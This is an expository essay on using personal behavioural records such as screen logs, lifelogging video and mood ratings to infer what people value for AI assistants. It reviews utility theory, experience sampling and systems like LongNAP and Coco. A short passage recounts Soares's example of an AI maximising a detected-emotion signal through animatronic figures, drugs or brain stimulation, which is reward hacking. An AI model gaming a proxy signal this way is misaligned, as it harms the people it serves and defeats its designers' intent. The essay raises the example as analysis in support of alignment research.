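# Whether comprehensive personal behavioral records can ground value learning for AI assistants

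## The question and the concepts it uses

In value learning, an AI system works out what a person values from evidence instead of being given a fixed goal. Its main technical form is preference inference, estimating what someone prefers from their behaviour, ratings or words. Both ideas are older than today's AI assistants, but assistants have changed the evidence. An assistant with access to someone's screen, messages, location and body sensors can compile a personal record, a dense and continuous log of that person's life, and search it for signs of what they want. Psychologists have found, however, that people's expectations of an experience, their feelings during it, their memories of it and their choices are often inconsistent. A personal record with traces of all four may therefore support several incompatible accounts of the same person's values.

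Suppose a user's phone log records her scrolling through short videos every night from about eleven until one. She has agreed to rate her mood at random moments, and her ratings during those hours are low. When the assistant asks the next morning how the evening went, she says it was neither good nor bad. She has also told the assistant more than once that she would like to scroll less. What should the assistant conclude?

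The log fits four different readings. If the assistant goes by her behaviour, scrolling is among the things she most wants at eleven at night, and it would help by lining up better videos. If it goes by her mood ratings, those two hours are a daily loss that it ought to help her avoid. If it goes by her answer in the morning, it has no reason to do anything. If it goes by her stated wish, it has a reason to step in, but the wish leaves open how far.

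Her low ratings during scrolling are also weak evidence about scrolling unless they can be compared with her mood beforehand. She may be in poor spirits every night by eleven, and scrolling may lift them a little. In the study *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood*, participants answered prompts by text message. Those who were already on their phones rated their mood from 1 to 7 twice, once for the present moment and once for the time before they picked up the phone. The "before" rating relies on memory, so the comparison is imperfect.

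The case is also not typical. *Smartphone use in a large US adult population* compared objective measures of phone use with mood and found no association between social-app use and mood in the same week, either across people or relative to a person's own usual level. For other apps, heavier users reported lower mood than lighter users, but people reported better mood in weeks when they used those apps more than usual. An assistant that applied the pattern across people to one person's week would, on average, have got the direction wrong. The wish to cut back is easier to find in real life. In the interview study *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, students described feeling guilty about wasted time after long sessions on their phones.

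### Why researchers want values learned from evidence

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argued that people cannot safely write their values down as a goal for a very capable machine. A goal simple enough to write leaves out most of what people care about, and a system that optimises it will often push whatever the goal omits to an extreme. His example is a proposal that Hibbard made in 2001: train a recogniser to detect positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent system that acts so as to produce as much of it as possible. The system would do best by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. If the designers then insist on real humans, it can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. (An assistant that estimated mood from a wristband and acted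 only to raise the estimate would be a modest version of the same machine.)

Soares's alternative is that a system could perhaps learn what people value much as systems learn to recognise cats in a video. Hardly anyone could write a rule by hand that picks out cats, but engineers can train a system to do it from labelled examples. He noted that the people who supply the evidence may have "poor introspective access to their own goals", a difficulty that is directly relevant to the scrolling case.

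Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have mostly worked from choices and comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function a person acts on from observed behaviour, given an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind they preferred. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist". They connect it with the economists' idea of revealed preference, which holds that a person's choices directly show what they prefer and how strongly. Besides pointing out the limits of inference from behaviour, they object that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, which a system that models only the preferences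 leaves out. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, describes the same assumption in most AI systems deployed at scale, namely that a system that behaves in line with people's preferences will also behave in line with their values.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four heavily cited papers, and selected 94 for close reading. Two annotators read each paper with a list of thirteen questions. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences in place of values, while 9% worked from principles, and that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values". About 90% treated values as measurable, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 53% treated values as static.

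Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues put agreement between annotators at around 85% overall, but the fifteen rates in their table average about 70%. The annotators agreed well on whether a paper treats values as measurable (88.8%) and on whether it works from preferences or principles (85.5%). They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value at all, which is low after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and barely half the time on whether it treats values as static. The choice of starting papers also matters, because they include the work that established training on human preferences, and papers that cite such work were always likely to discuss preferences. Even so, *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, also found that researchers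 often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely. The broad finding is probably right: researchers have developed elaborate methods for learning preferences but have said rather little about what preferences are evidence of.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists had already had a similar argument. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, pointed out that the word "utility" has had two different meanings. Jeremy Bentham used it in 1789 to mean pleasure and pain. Later economists gradually came to use it for the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which they infer from choices and then use to explain choices. They defended the change by arguing that nobody can observe or measure feelings, and that doing so is unnecessary because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. Kahneman and colleagues disputed both claims.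 They called the modern notion decision utility and the older one experienced utility, and set out to show that the two can differ.

They illustrate this with a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but different experienced utility, and an observer who saw only his choices would never discover the difference. The scroller also goes back every night to something she rates badly while it is happening, but she can remember her evenings and has an opinion about them, so the assistant has more to go on than choices alone.

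Experienced utility divides further. Its basic unit is momentary affect, which Kahneman calls "instant utility". Remembered utility is a person's later verdict on the whole episode, and predicted utility is what the person believes about experiences still to come. The 1997 scheme covers feelings and choices but not reflective judgement, which reflects a concern in more recent alignment work. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), for example, calls for systems that can tell enduring values from fleeting preferences. Each of the five is a signal, meaning a stream of evidence about what a person values.

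| Signal | Definition | In the scrolling case |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary affect | How good or bad a person feels at a given moment, from a report or measurement at that moment | The low ratings between eleven and one |
| Remembered utility | A person's overall rating of an episode after it has ended | "Neither good nor bad", the next morning |
| Predicted utility | How good or bad a person expects a future episode to feel | Missing: she never made a forecast |
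| Choice (decision utility) | The weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, as an observer infers it from them | Two hours, every night |
| Reflective judgement | What a person endorses after considering the relevant facts and their own past reactions | Perhaps the wish to scroll less |

The gap in the third row is hard to fill. When she opens the app at eleven, she may expect two pleasant hours, or expect very little and carry on out of habit. The log would be the same in both cases. The assistant could ask her just before eleven what she expects, but the question might well change what she does next.

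The last row includes "perhaps" because a remark she makes while feeling guilty is a stated wish, which may not survive reflection. She has not looked at her mood ratings, and she may not have thought about what she would do with the two hours instead or whether she would feel any better doing it. After considering this, she might hold the wish more firmly, or she might drop it because she decides that a dull evening habit is harmless.

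Kahneman and colleagues also define total utility, the sum of momentary affect over an episode with each moment weighted by its duration, which they derive from a short set of axioms. Nobody reports this quantity, so an analyst has to construct it. Suppose the scroller's mood is −1 for 120 minutes, on a scale where zero is neutral, and that earlier in the day she spent 20 minutes at −3 in an argument with a colleague. The argument comes to −60 and the scrolling to −120. By this measure, the scrolling was the worse part of her day, although she would probably mention the argument if someone asked.

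Such a sum does not measure everything she values. Kahneman and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already identified experienced utility as a relevant criterion. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child may give low ratings at every prompt, but a sensible assistant would not advise them to go to bed.

### How researchers collect reports of feeling

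The mood ratings in the scrolling case come from experience sampling, in which researchers prompt people at random times in daily life to report what they are doing and how they feel. *New developments in experience sampling methodology* (Tuerlinckx, Kuppens and colleagues, 2026) describes participants typically answering several times a day on a smartphone. Peeters and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the designs that researchers use, say the aim is to capture things "in real-time and real-life contexts". Some studies tie the prompts to events instead of the clock, and Cobb and Gross compared the two arrangements in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*. An event-based prompt might reach the scroller whenever she opened the video app.

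The day reconstruction method is a less burdensome substitute for constant prompting. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues introduced it in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), with reports from 909 employed women. Participants first divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the commute, and note when each began and ended and what they were doing. They need not show this diary to anyone. After finishing it, they rate how they felt during each episode. According to *As cold as a fish?*, a later study that used the method, the separate first phase is meant to stop people from concentrating on the more memorable events. *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* reports that the original paper version takes 45 to 75 minutes.

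Dockray and colleagues collected both reconstructed ratings and ratings from the moment itself from 94 working women. The two correlated at 0.58 to 0.90 across people, after adjusting for measurement error, according to the summary in *Prevalence of Suicidal Ideation and Its Association with Positive Affect in Working Women*. The methods therefore agreed fairly well about which women felt better or worse than others, but they could still disagree about how one woman felt on a particular Tuesday at midnight. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method*, which used both methods to assess the same moments, found that agreement varied considerably with the focus of the analysis. A day reconstruction rating still relies on memory, though with a diary to support it. If the scroller wrote down "in bed, on phone, eleven to one" and then rated that episode,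 she might give a lower figure than her offhand "neither good nor bad".

### What a record can reveal, and what should decide

The scrolling case raises two questions. What can a personal record reveal about each signal, and how can each signal be wrong? When the signals disagree, which should determine what the assistant does?

Better measurement will not settle which of a person's feelings, choices and wishes should have authority. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined "a psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure", with a person's happiness given by the area under the resulting curve. Such a machine could show beyond doubt that the scroller feels low at midnight, but not whether that feeling should count for more than her nightly choice or her wish to stop. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls for alignment methods that detect conflicts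 between short-term and long-term objectives and balance them, and it warns against replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare. These requirements rule out the crudest answers but leave open which of the others is right.

Kahneman and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the toasters, which was whether other people should respect the amnesic's indifference even though it will lead to a shock. They rejected the common argument against paternalism that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them. But they did not endorse paternalism, and they thought the value of freedom and the risk that someone will abuse coercive power made a sounder case against it. An assistant that can hide the video app, or make it slower to open, already has a little coercive power.

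## What a dense personal record contains and what it leaves out

Around 2000 Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, set out to keep his whole life on a computer. He digitised his letters, papers and photographs, and later added phone calls, web pages and pictures from a wearable camera. His project, MyLifeBits, was mostly an archive for finding things again. Other people wanted the computer to act on what it held. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) traces this ambition to Apple's Knowledge Navigator, a 1987 concept video in which an assistant blocks an unwelcome phone call and looks up material while its user puzzles over a question. The paper also mentions LifeBrowser, which analysed people's calendars and mailboxes to work out which events they found important.

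Consumer software now combines the two. Microsoft's Windows Recall continuously takes screenshots of what a person does on a PC, according to Android Authority. OpenAI released a similar feature, Chronicle, in April 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex*. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* that OpenAI had replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which logs actions instead of images. In September, OpenAI added a plugin that takes notes in meetings, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

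| Feature | What it captures | How long the raw material lasts | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronicle | Screenshots, without audio | 6 hours | Text notes on the user's computer |
| Computer History | Clicks, keystrokes, shortcuts and app switches, without screenshots or audio | 48 hours | Text notes on the user's computer |
| Meetings plugin | Speech in meetings | Until the notes are ready | Summaries with action items |

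ChatGPT users can also connect their mail, calendars, bank accounts and health data. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a version that continuously monitors the screen, meetings and calls might appear within six months (IANS, *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance*, 2026).

These products delete the raw material quickly, which is good for privacy but limits value learning. Only a language model's summary remains, and the model selects what goes into it before anyone knows which questions will matter. If the scroller from the previous section later wanted to know how her evenings had really gone, the assistant could consult only its notes, because the raw material would be gone.

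### Years of first-person video

A much richer record is possible in principle. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality*, a 2024 proposal, argues that many mental processes could explain the text language models learn from, because people edit what they publish and the finished page shows little of the thinking behind it. Video recorded from a person's own point of view, all day for years, should leave fewer possible explanations.

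The plan is for 1,000 volunteers to wear a camera for 14 hours a day over five years. That would yield about 25.6 million hours of footage, or 2,900 years, compared with the roughly 200 years of video used to train the open model Stable Video Diffusion. The estimated cost is just under $1.4 million: $300,000 for cameras, $770,000 for storage at $10 a terabyte, and $300,000 for running the project. The running costs include only $60,000 a year to recruit and look after a thousand people, and the estimate excludes paying them or training a model. The total is surely too low, although a leading AI company could afford ten times as much.

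A model trained on this footage would predict a person's next actions from everything that person had recorded so far. According to the proposal, the model's values would therefore be no worse than those of the people it imitates. The author concedes that video does not capture inner thoughts, and that a model fitted only to behaviour could differ more from a human mind in how it works than one built from brain scans. The author still expects video to contain enough information to keep the model close to human thinking, but offers no experimental evidence.

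A model that faithfully imitated the scroller would open the video app at eleven, rate its mood as low at midnight, and tell anyone who asked that it would like to scroll less. It would reproduce the conflict between her signals along with the signals themselves. That may be good enough for the proposal's main purpose of avoiding machines with inhuman goals, but an assistant has to determine which signals to act on.

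One commenter made the more practical objection that most video has very low information density and that a text description could replace it. The author's discussion with another reader suggests a partial answer, which is that video might catch the subtler parts of a life, such as laughing at a barista's joke. A caption can record that someone laughed, but it will probably leave out whether the laugh was warm or polite.

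Harris (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life from a Week of First-Person Video?*, tested the text-based approach on himself. He wore a head-mounted camera for 62 hours over a week and lost 8 of them to a malfunction. He took one still image every 30 seconds from the remaining 54 hours, 6,480 in all. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, described each image and condensed the descriptions into summaries covering a minute, ten minutes, an hour and a day. Harris then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 3,625 summaries, training them to predict the next token, roughly the next word. The experiment cost $92.04.

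Harris put thirteen questions about himself to each model. GPT-4o answered seven correctly, four approximately and two wrongly, while GPT-4o mini answered two correctly, five approximately and six wrongly. GPT-4o correctly identified him as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, although he had never filmed on campus. Both models correctly answered that he was allergic to nuts, perhaps because he had eaten several sandwiches with sunflower-seed spread. They also invented names for his cat and his girlfriend. When Harris asked GPT-4o how it knew that he was 28, it gave a birthdate of October 12, 1994, which appeared nowhere in the data and would have made him 30.

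Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But only one of the thirteen questions, about Harris's favourite sport, came close to what he values. GPT-4o answered "football" after three days of data and "wrestling", the correct answer, after a week. The summaries had a less obvious fault. One described an hour of his activities as "reflecting his structured yet relaxed approach to life", a judgement that GPT-4o mini added while writing the record. Fine-tuning then treated that judgement the same way as the facts about what Harris had done.

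### From screenshots to a model of the user

A screen is easier to record than a life, and most recent systems start there. The general user model of Shaikh and colleagues is a list of statements about a person in ordinary English, each with a confidence attached. It grows in stages:

1. A vision model transcribes what is on the screen.
2. A language model proposes statements that the transcript supports, writes out its reasoning, and rates its confidence in each statement from 1 to 10. It also estimates how fast each will go out of date.
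3. The system searches its existing list for related statements.
4. The language model rewrites the old statements in the light of the new ones and rates its confidence again.

A separate check tries to keep out anything the user would not expect the system to record.

In the paper's worked example, the list contains the statement that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. The system merges this with a new statement, also at 6, that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The result is "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Two observations are reasonable evidence of a habit, but "distracted" implies that the user should have been doing something else, and neither observation shows whether the user would agree.

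Shaikh and colleagues prompted existing models to make accurate statements about people, rather than training this system towards a target of its own. They then asked those people whether the statements were true. In the first test, 18 participants each supplied their last 200 emails and judged 76% of the statements correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. In the second, five people used an assistant called Gumbo, which monitored their screens for five days, and judged 79% of the statements correct. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did.

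The confidence ratings are less impressive than the accuracy. Shaikh and colleagues scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the truth (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The score was 0.17 for the emails and 0.28 for the screens, and they call the statements calibrated in both cases. But a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, which is better than the score for the screens. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements, which is safer than too much confidence in false ones.

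Some of these statements went beyond facts about work. One described a participant as unhappy with their job and another described someone as possibly stressed by unread messages, and the people concerned confirmed both. The system also noted that one participant enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered a few ideas for their honeymoon and left the rest of the planning to them. A record can evidently support some sensible guesses about what a person cares about.

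*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, by Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), is instead about predicting what the user will do next. The data came from 20 people whose phones took screenshots throughout four weeks in 2021, producing 1.9 million images from about 1,800 hours of use. A vision model turned the images into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The predictor, LongNAP, takes the last 16 actions and generates a guess about what is going on. It uses the guess to search its notes on the person's past, revises the guess, and then predicts the next 8 actions, which cover about two minutes.

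Training needs no human labels, because the developers can wait and see what the person does. Another language model compares the predicted actions with the real ones and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, which serves as the reward. On the held-out fourth week of data, LongNAP averaged 0.38. The best competing method, a prompted Gemini model with access to the person's history, averaged 0.27. Of LongNAP's predictions, 17.1% met the researchers' threshold of 0.5 for a good match, as did about 26% of the tenth it was most confident in. The same language model supplied both the training reward and the test score, which could inflate LongNAP's results, but two of the researchers also compared outputs by hand and usually preferred LongNAP's.

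One of the two most predictable people in the study used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, but that doesn't show that this person cared most about surveys.

In November, *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presented Coco, which goes further and acts on its model of the user. Every few seconds, an "observer agent" reads the screen and writes down what the user has been doing, what the user probably intends, whether help would be welcome, and why. These notes go into a long-term memory, where the method from the general user model turns them into broader statements about the person. The most recent notes and the most relevant statements become context for the next decision. When the observer decides that help would be welcome, a second agent prepares it.

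Coco then records the user's reaction as a training signal, with a 1 if the user engages with the suggestion and a 0 if the user rejects it. This rule alone would train the observer to stay silent, since only suggestions it makes can be rejected. Coco therefore also searches the record for moments when the observer stayed silent and the user later got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and counts the silence as a mistake. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these moments show possible opportunities to help, not confirmed preferences. Coco uses the corrected examples to rewrite the observer's instructions or adjust its weights.

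They tested Coco first on simulated users. A language model played four fictional people with different tastes for help and labelled thousands of screen images accordingly. The measure was F1, which combines the share of suggestions that were welcome with the share of needs that the system noticed:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of welcome suggestions, FP the number of unwelcome ones and FN the number of missed needs. With one small model, feedback raised Coco's average F1 from 0.19 to 0.48. Nearly all of the gain came from the two fictional users who wanted plenty of help, whose scores rose from 0.04 to 0.52 and from 0.14 to 0.81. The score stayed at 0.39 for a user who wanted help only when stuck, and rose from 0.18 to 0.21 for a fourth, "reserved" user. The false alarm rate also rose, from 5% to 25%. Coco had mostly learned to make more suggestions, which suits users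 who want frequent help.

Ten real people then used Coco for a week. A thumbs-up counted as a welcome suggestion, and a thumbs-down or a dismissal without fully opening the suggestion counted as an unwelcome one. A direct request while Coco was silent counted as a missed need. Average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten people received nothing they found helpful on the first day, but all six received something helpful later.

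This result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and F1 can rise even when timing doesn't improve. If someone gives five thumbs-up, dismisses five suggestions and makes ten requests, the score is 0.40. If the same person gets bored with asking and makes only two requests, the score rises to 0.59 with the same suggestions.

### Predicting people and helping them

Suppose two people leave identical phone logs, both scrolling from eleven until one. One looks forward to it all day, while the other feels worse because of it and wishes it would stop. LongNAP's reward depends only on how well its predictions match the log, so training would produce the same model for both people.

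A longer record would help somewhat. The second person might search for advice on cutting down, or delete the app one Sunday and reinstall it on Tuesday, and a good predictor would learn this pattern. But it would treat the deletion as just another action to predict, because nothing in the training target marks the deletion as a better guide to what the person wants than the earlier scrolling.

Shaikh and colleagues point out that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. This becomes a practical problem once an assistant acts on its predictions. They have released a simple demonstration of such an assistant, SleepWalk, which passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that can operate a computer. In the 2025 paper, its authors joked that an accurate user model might cancel someone's meetings with an academic adviser to make more time for ice cream, and they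 disagreed about whether this would count as help.

Acceptance is better evidence than prediction, because the person has at least seen the offer. It may be quite good evidence in the office work that Coco supports, since someone who gives a thumbs-up to a finished draft probably wanted one. But people usually click before they experience the consequences. Coco would record a success if the scroller at eleven accepted its offer to line up more videos. If she dismissed a reminder that she had wanted to stop, it would record a failure and become less likely to remind her again. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable behaviour, which a later section discusses. Their study could not have detected this, because they collected only the ratings, dismissals and requests.

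A person's approval can also fail to reflect a real benefit. One participant in the Gumbo study had put off listening to a podcast that an adviser had recommended. Gumbo produced an outline meant to connect the podcast to the participant's research. The participant thought the outline was decent but called the connections "total garbage". Still, the outline prompted them to listen to the podcast and then work for hours on what they had heard. A system that learned only from the participant's opinion of the connections would have learned not to produce the outline.

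Other developers have tried to improve the target. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, trained a model to write short portraits of people from their searches and clicks. Part of the reward is for "truthfulness", which another language model scores by judging whether the log supports the portrait. A portrait could score perfectly while describing habits that its subject regrets. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained a proactive assistant on the preferences of simulated people, then adapted it to individuals through simple feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. Most of the preferences concern how the assistant should behave, such as when it may interrupt and how much it should explain. Only one of the five categories,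 the user's priorities among tasks and goals, is about what people want for themselves.

### What the record lacks

The most obvious gap in the record is the person's feelings. An assistant can sometimes guess them, as the remark about unread messages shows, but even a guess that the person later confirms is not a measurement of how they felt at the time. The next section discusses whether wearable sensors or other traces can provide that measurement.

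The record also often leaves out why people act as they do. From a participant's delivery emails, the general user model inferred that the participant valued convenience and would pay for it. That may be true, but someone who is ill, has no car or works late would receive the same emails. The reason matters to an assistant because someone who loves takeaway food would welcome a new restaurant, while someone too tired to cook might prefer a lighter week. Sometimes the record does reveal the reason, as it may have with Harris's sandwiches. More often, several reasons fit the record, and the assistant has to ask the person which one is right.

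Aாrecord also leaves out the options a person never saw. A shopping log can show which products someone viewed, liked and bought, but only among those the site displayed. One Gumbo user watched people play video games online. Gumbo used the user's pauses and replays to infer which game characters interested them, and it suggested other players who used the same characters. The user enjoyed the suggestions, but Gumbo could not infer whether they would have enjoyed joining a choir more, because no choir had ever appeared on the screen.

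Finally, much of life happens away from the sensors. For 爱范儿's *ChatGPT 能监控电脑了，体验过后我决定让他多看两眼* (2026), a reviewer at a Chinese technology site asked ChatGPT what they had been doing before lunch, without saying when lunch was. Computer History showed no activity from about 12:01 until 12:48, so ChatGPT inferred that this was the lunch break. The inference was sensible, but a difficult phone call with a parent would have left the same gap.

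The gaps are also not random. Harris took his camera off to sleep and in places where filming would have been illegal or unethical. Computer History leaves out private browsing, and OpenAI recommends pausing it during communications with people who have not agreed to it, according to 9to5Mac. These are good rules, but they remove much of what people care about most, including much of what they do with other people. The scroller's phone log would show an evening with a close friend and an evening asleep on the sofa identically, as two hours without scrolling.

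## Momentary feeling: how it is measured and whether a record can show it

The scroller's phone log shows when she opened the video app and when she put the phone down. Only her mood ratings show how she felt in between. The first section multiplied each rating by the number of minutes it lasted, so two hours of scrolling at −1 (−120) came out worse than a twenty-minute argument at −3 (−60). A small change in the assumptions behind that calculation would reverse the result.

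### How ratings become a total

Kahneman and colleagues describe an episode by its utility profile, the curve of a person's momentary affect from beginning to end. They propose three axioms for comparing profiles:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, to a profile does not change its total utility.
2. Raising the affect at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of a profile with a part that has higher total utility raises the total of the whole.

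The third axiom implies separability, which means that the value of a stretch of time does not depend on what comes before or after it. Kahneman and colleagues prove that the three axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks profiles by an integral:

U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the person's affect at time t, T is the length of the episode, and v is a function that never decreases and assigns zero to a neutral feeling. Time neutrality means that only the time spent at each level of affect matters, not the order of the moments, so an hour of misery has the same weight at the beginning of a holiday as at the end.

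The formula needs v because ratings may be only ordinal. The scroller's −3 is worse than her −1, but it need not be three times as bad. If one minute of the argument was as bad as ten minutes of scrolling, the argument comes to −200 and the scrolling stays at −120. The totals are equal if one minute of the argument was as bad as six minutes of scrolling. A fourth axiom says that adding the same amount of affect to two profiles, for the same length of time, never changes which is better. This makes differences between ratings meaningful, so v is no longer needed. The calculation in the first section relied on this axiom. A phone log cannot show how many minutes of scrolling are as bad as one minute of arguing, so someone has to judge it, and the scroller is the obvious person to ask.

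Random prompts make the integral practical to estimate because nobody has to rate every minute. If a prompt is equally likely to arrive at any minute of an episode, the average answer multiplied by the episode's length estimates the area under the curve.

### Objections to adding up moments

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts both separability and time neutrality. He illustrates his doubt about separability with John, who plays football and drinks a beer. If the football comes first, John rates the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If the beer comes first, he rates it 5, then plays on a full stomach and rates the game −3, for a total of 2. Mitrouchev asks how the order can be irrelevant when the totals differ so much. He suggests a condition of "Time Distance", under which separability holds only for episodes far enough apart that neither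 affects how the other feels.

Kahneman and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection in 1997. They claim separability only for feelings and agree that it is unreasonable for events, since a strenuous afternoon walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer. In John's case, changing the order of the events changed the feelings, and the totals of 13 and 2 correctly reflect that change. A counterexample would need the same feelings in a different order to have a different total. Mitrouchev says that feelings cannot be rearranged at will once they include the effects of earlier and later events. That is true, but calculating the integral only requires adding up feelings in whatever order they occurred.

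His example is still a useful warning for assistants, because it shows that a rating applies to a moment, not an activity. John gave a 7 to a beer after football. An assistant that recorded the 7 as his rating for beer in general and scheduled the beer before the match would disappoint him. Time Distance is a sensible rule of thumb for this kind of planning, since an assistant can probably swap a beer on Tuesday with a match on Saturday.

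Someone might also prefer an evening rated 3, 5 and 7 to one rated 7, 5 and 3, although the totals are equal. The ratings should already include any enjoyment she gets from the improvement, so if she still prefers the first evening, she values something besides how it feels.

Mitrouchev questions time neutrality with the example of a man who feels −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening. The man may think that his evenings deserve more weight than his mornings. Mitrouchev compares him with a person the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined in 1984, who is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday and would choose agony on Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers that irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. Mitrouchev wonders whether people always need a reason. The cat's owner probably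 has one, which is that his home life matters more to him than his job. But that is a judgement about how important the two activities are, and total utility measures only how they feel. The measure should therefore weight both times equally, even if he cares more about his evenings.

A more serious difficulty is that the theory needs each rating to cover everything relevant about a moment. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) points out that people asked at a party how happy they are may report their happiness about the party and leave out their worry about a medical test. Patients rating their pain during a procedure may also feel fear, hope or curiosity, which a pain scale may miss. *Doing well-being* describes an experience-sampling study with separate ratings for several kinds of well-being. Drinking and listening to music were typical of pleasure, whereas caring for others and religious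 activities were typical of meaning. These results give some reason to doubt that one number per moment is enough.

Even a complete rating does not show what caused the feeling. If the scroller is still upset at midnight about the argument with her colleague, that argument partly caused her −1. Read adds that an episode also affects how people feel before and after it. A party gives pleasure from the day the invitation arrives and for years afterwards in memory, and he could not think of an episode that would contribute the same amount to every life.

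### Where zero lies

Suppose someone spends an evening with friends and rates how they feel as 7 out of 10 for the first two hours and 4 for the last half hour. Whether that last half hour was worth having depends on which rating means "neither good nor bad".

| | If 0 is neutral | If 5 is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours at 7 | 14 | 4 |
| Extra half hour at 4 | +2 | −0.5 |
| Whole evening | 16 | 3.5 |

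With a neutral point of 0, an assistant should encourage her to stay. With a neutral point of 5, it should suggest going home.

The problem disappears when the options are equally long and all of them have ratings. If the scroller would rate two hours of reading at 5 and two hours of scrolling at 4, reading wins by 2 wherever zero lies, because moving zero changes both totals by the same amount. In general, moving the neutral point by c changes the difference between two options by c times the difference in their lengths. But if she stopped scrolling at eleven she might simply go to sleep, and nobody can rate their mood while asleep. An assistant that counted sleep as neutral would then get its whole answer from the position of zero. (It would also have to include how she felt the next day.)

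Kahneman and colleagues argue that the neutral point is real and stable. If someone puts each hand in a different pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral has shifted, but the neutral feeling is the same. In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) likewise holds that the dimension from good to bad has a natural zero.

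Mitrouchev is less confident. A woman who becomes rich enough for caviar may no longer enjoy tuna as much, and he doubts that her neutral point would stay the same. If she rates tuna lower because it really gives her less pleasure, the theory has no problem. But she may feel the same pleasure as before and rate it lower only because she has become stricter about what deserves a 7. That would be a problem, and her ratings would look identical in both cases. An assistant can label the middle of its scale "neither good nor bad" so that it doesn't have to guess where she puts zero today, but it would still need to check again next year.

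### Mood and the choice of activities

The largest study here used a French-language phone app that asked people at random times how they felt, from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy), and which of 25 activities they were doing. In *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities*, Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2016) analysed 245,006 questionnaires from 28,212 people who had answered at least two in a row within twelve hours. They tested whether mood at one questionnaire predicted activity at the next.

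Taquet and colleagues found that people in a worse mood were more likely to do pleasant activities later, and people in a better mood were more likely to do less pleasant ones, a pattern they call hedonic flexibility. If people simply improved their mood whenever they could, earlier mood would not predict the type of activity. If they attended to their mood mainly when it was extreme, both very good and very bad moods would lead to pleasant activities. A mood 10 points lower was associated with 12.9% higher odds of later doing sport, 9.2% higher odds of going out into nature and 6.8% higher odds of chatting. A mood 10 points higher was associated with 3.6% higher odds of housework, 5.1% higher odds of working and 5.7% higher odds of queuing. The researchers estimated that someone who scored 10 on a Sunday morning had a 4.32% chance of a nature walk that afternoon, compared with 2.08% for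 someone who scored 90. For cleaning the flat, the chances were 4.43% and 5.64%.

*Savoring the present* cites another study with a similar result, in which people sought pleasant company when they felt bad and were more content with solitude or duller company when they felt good.

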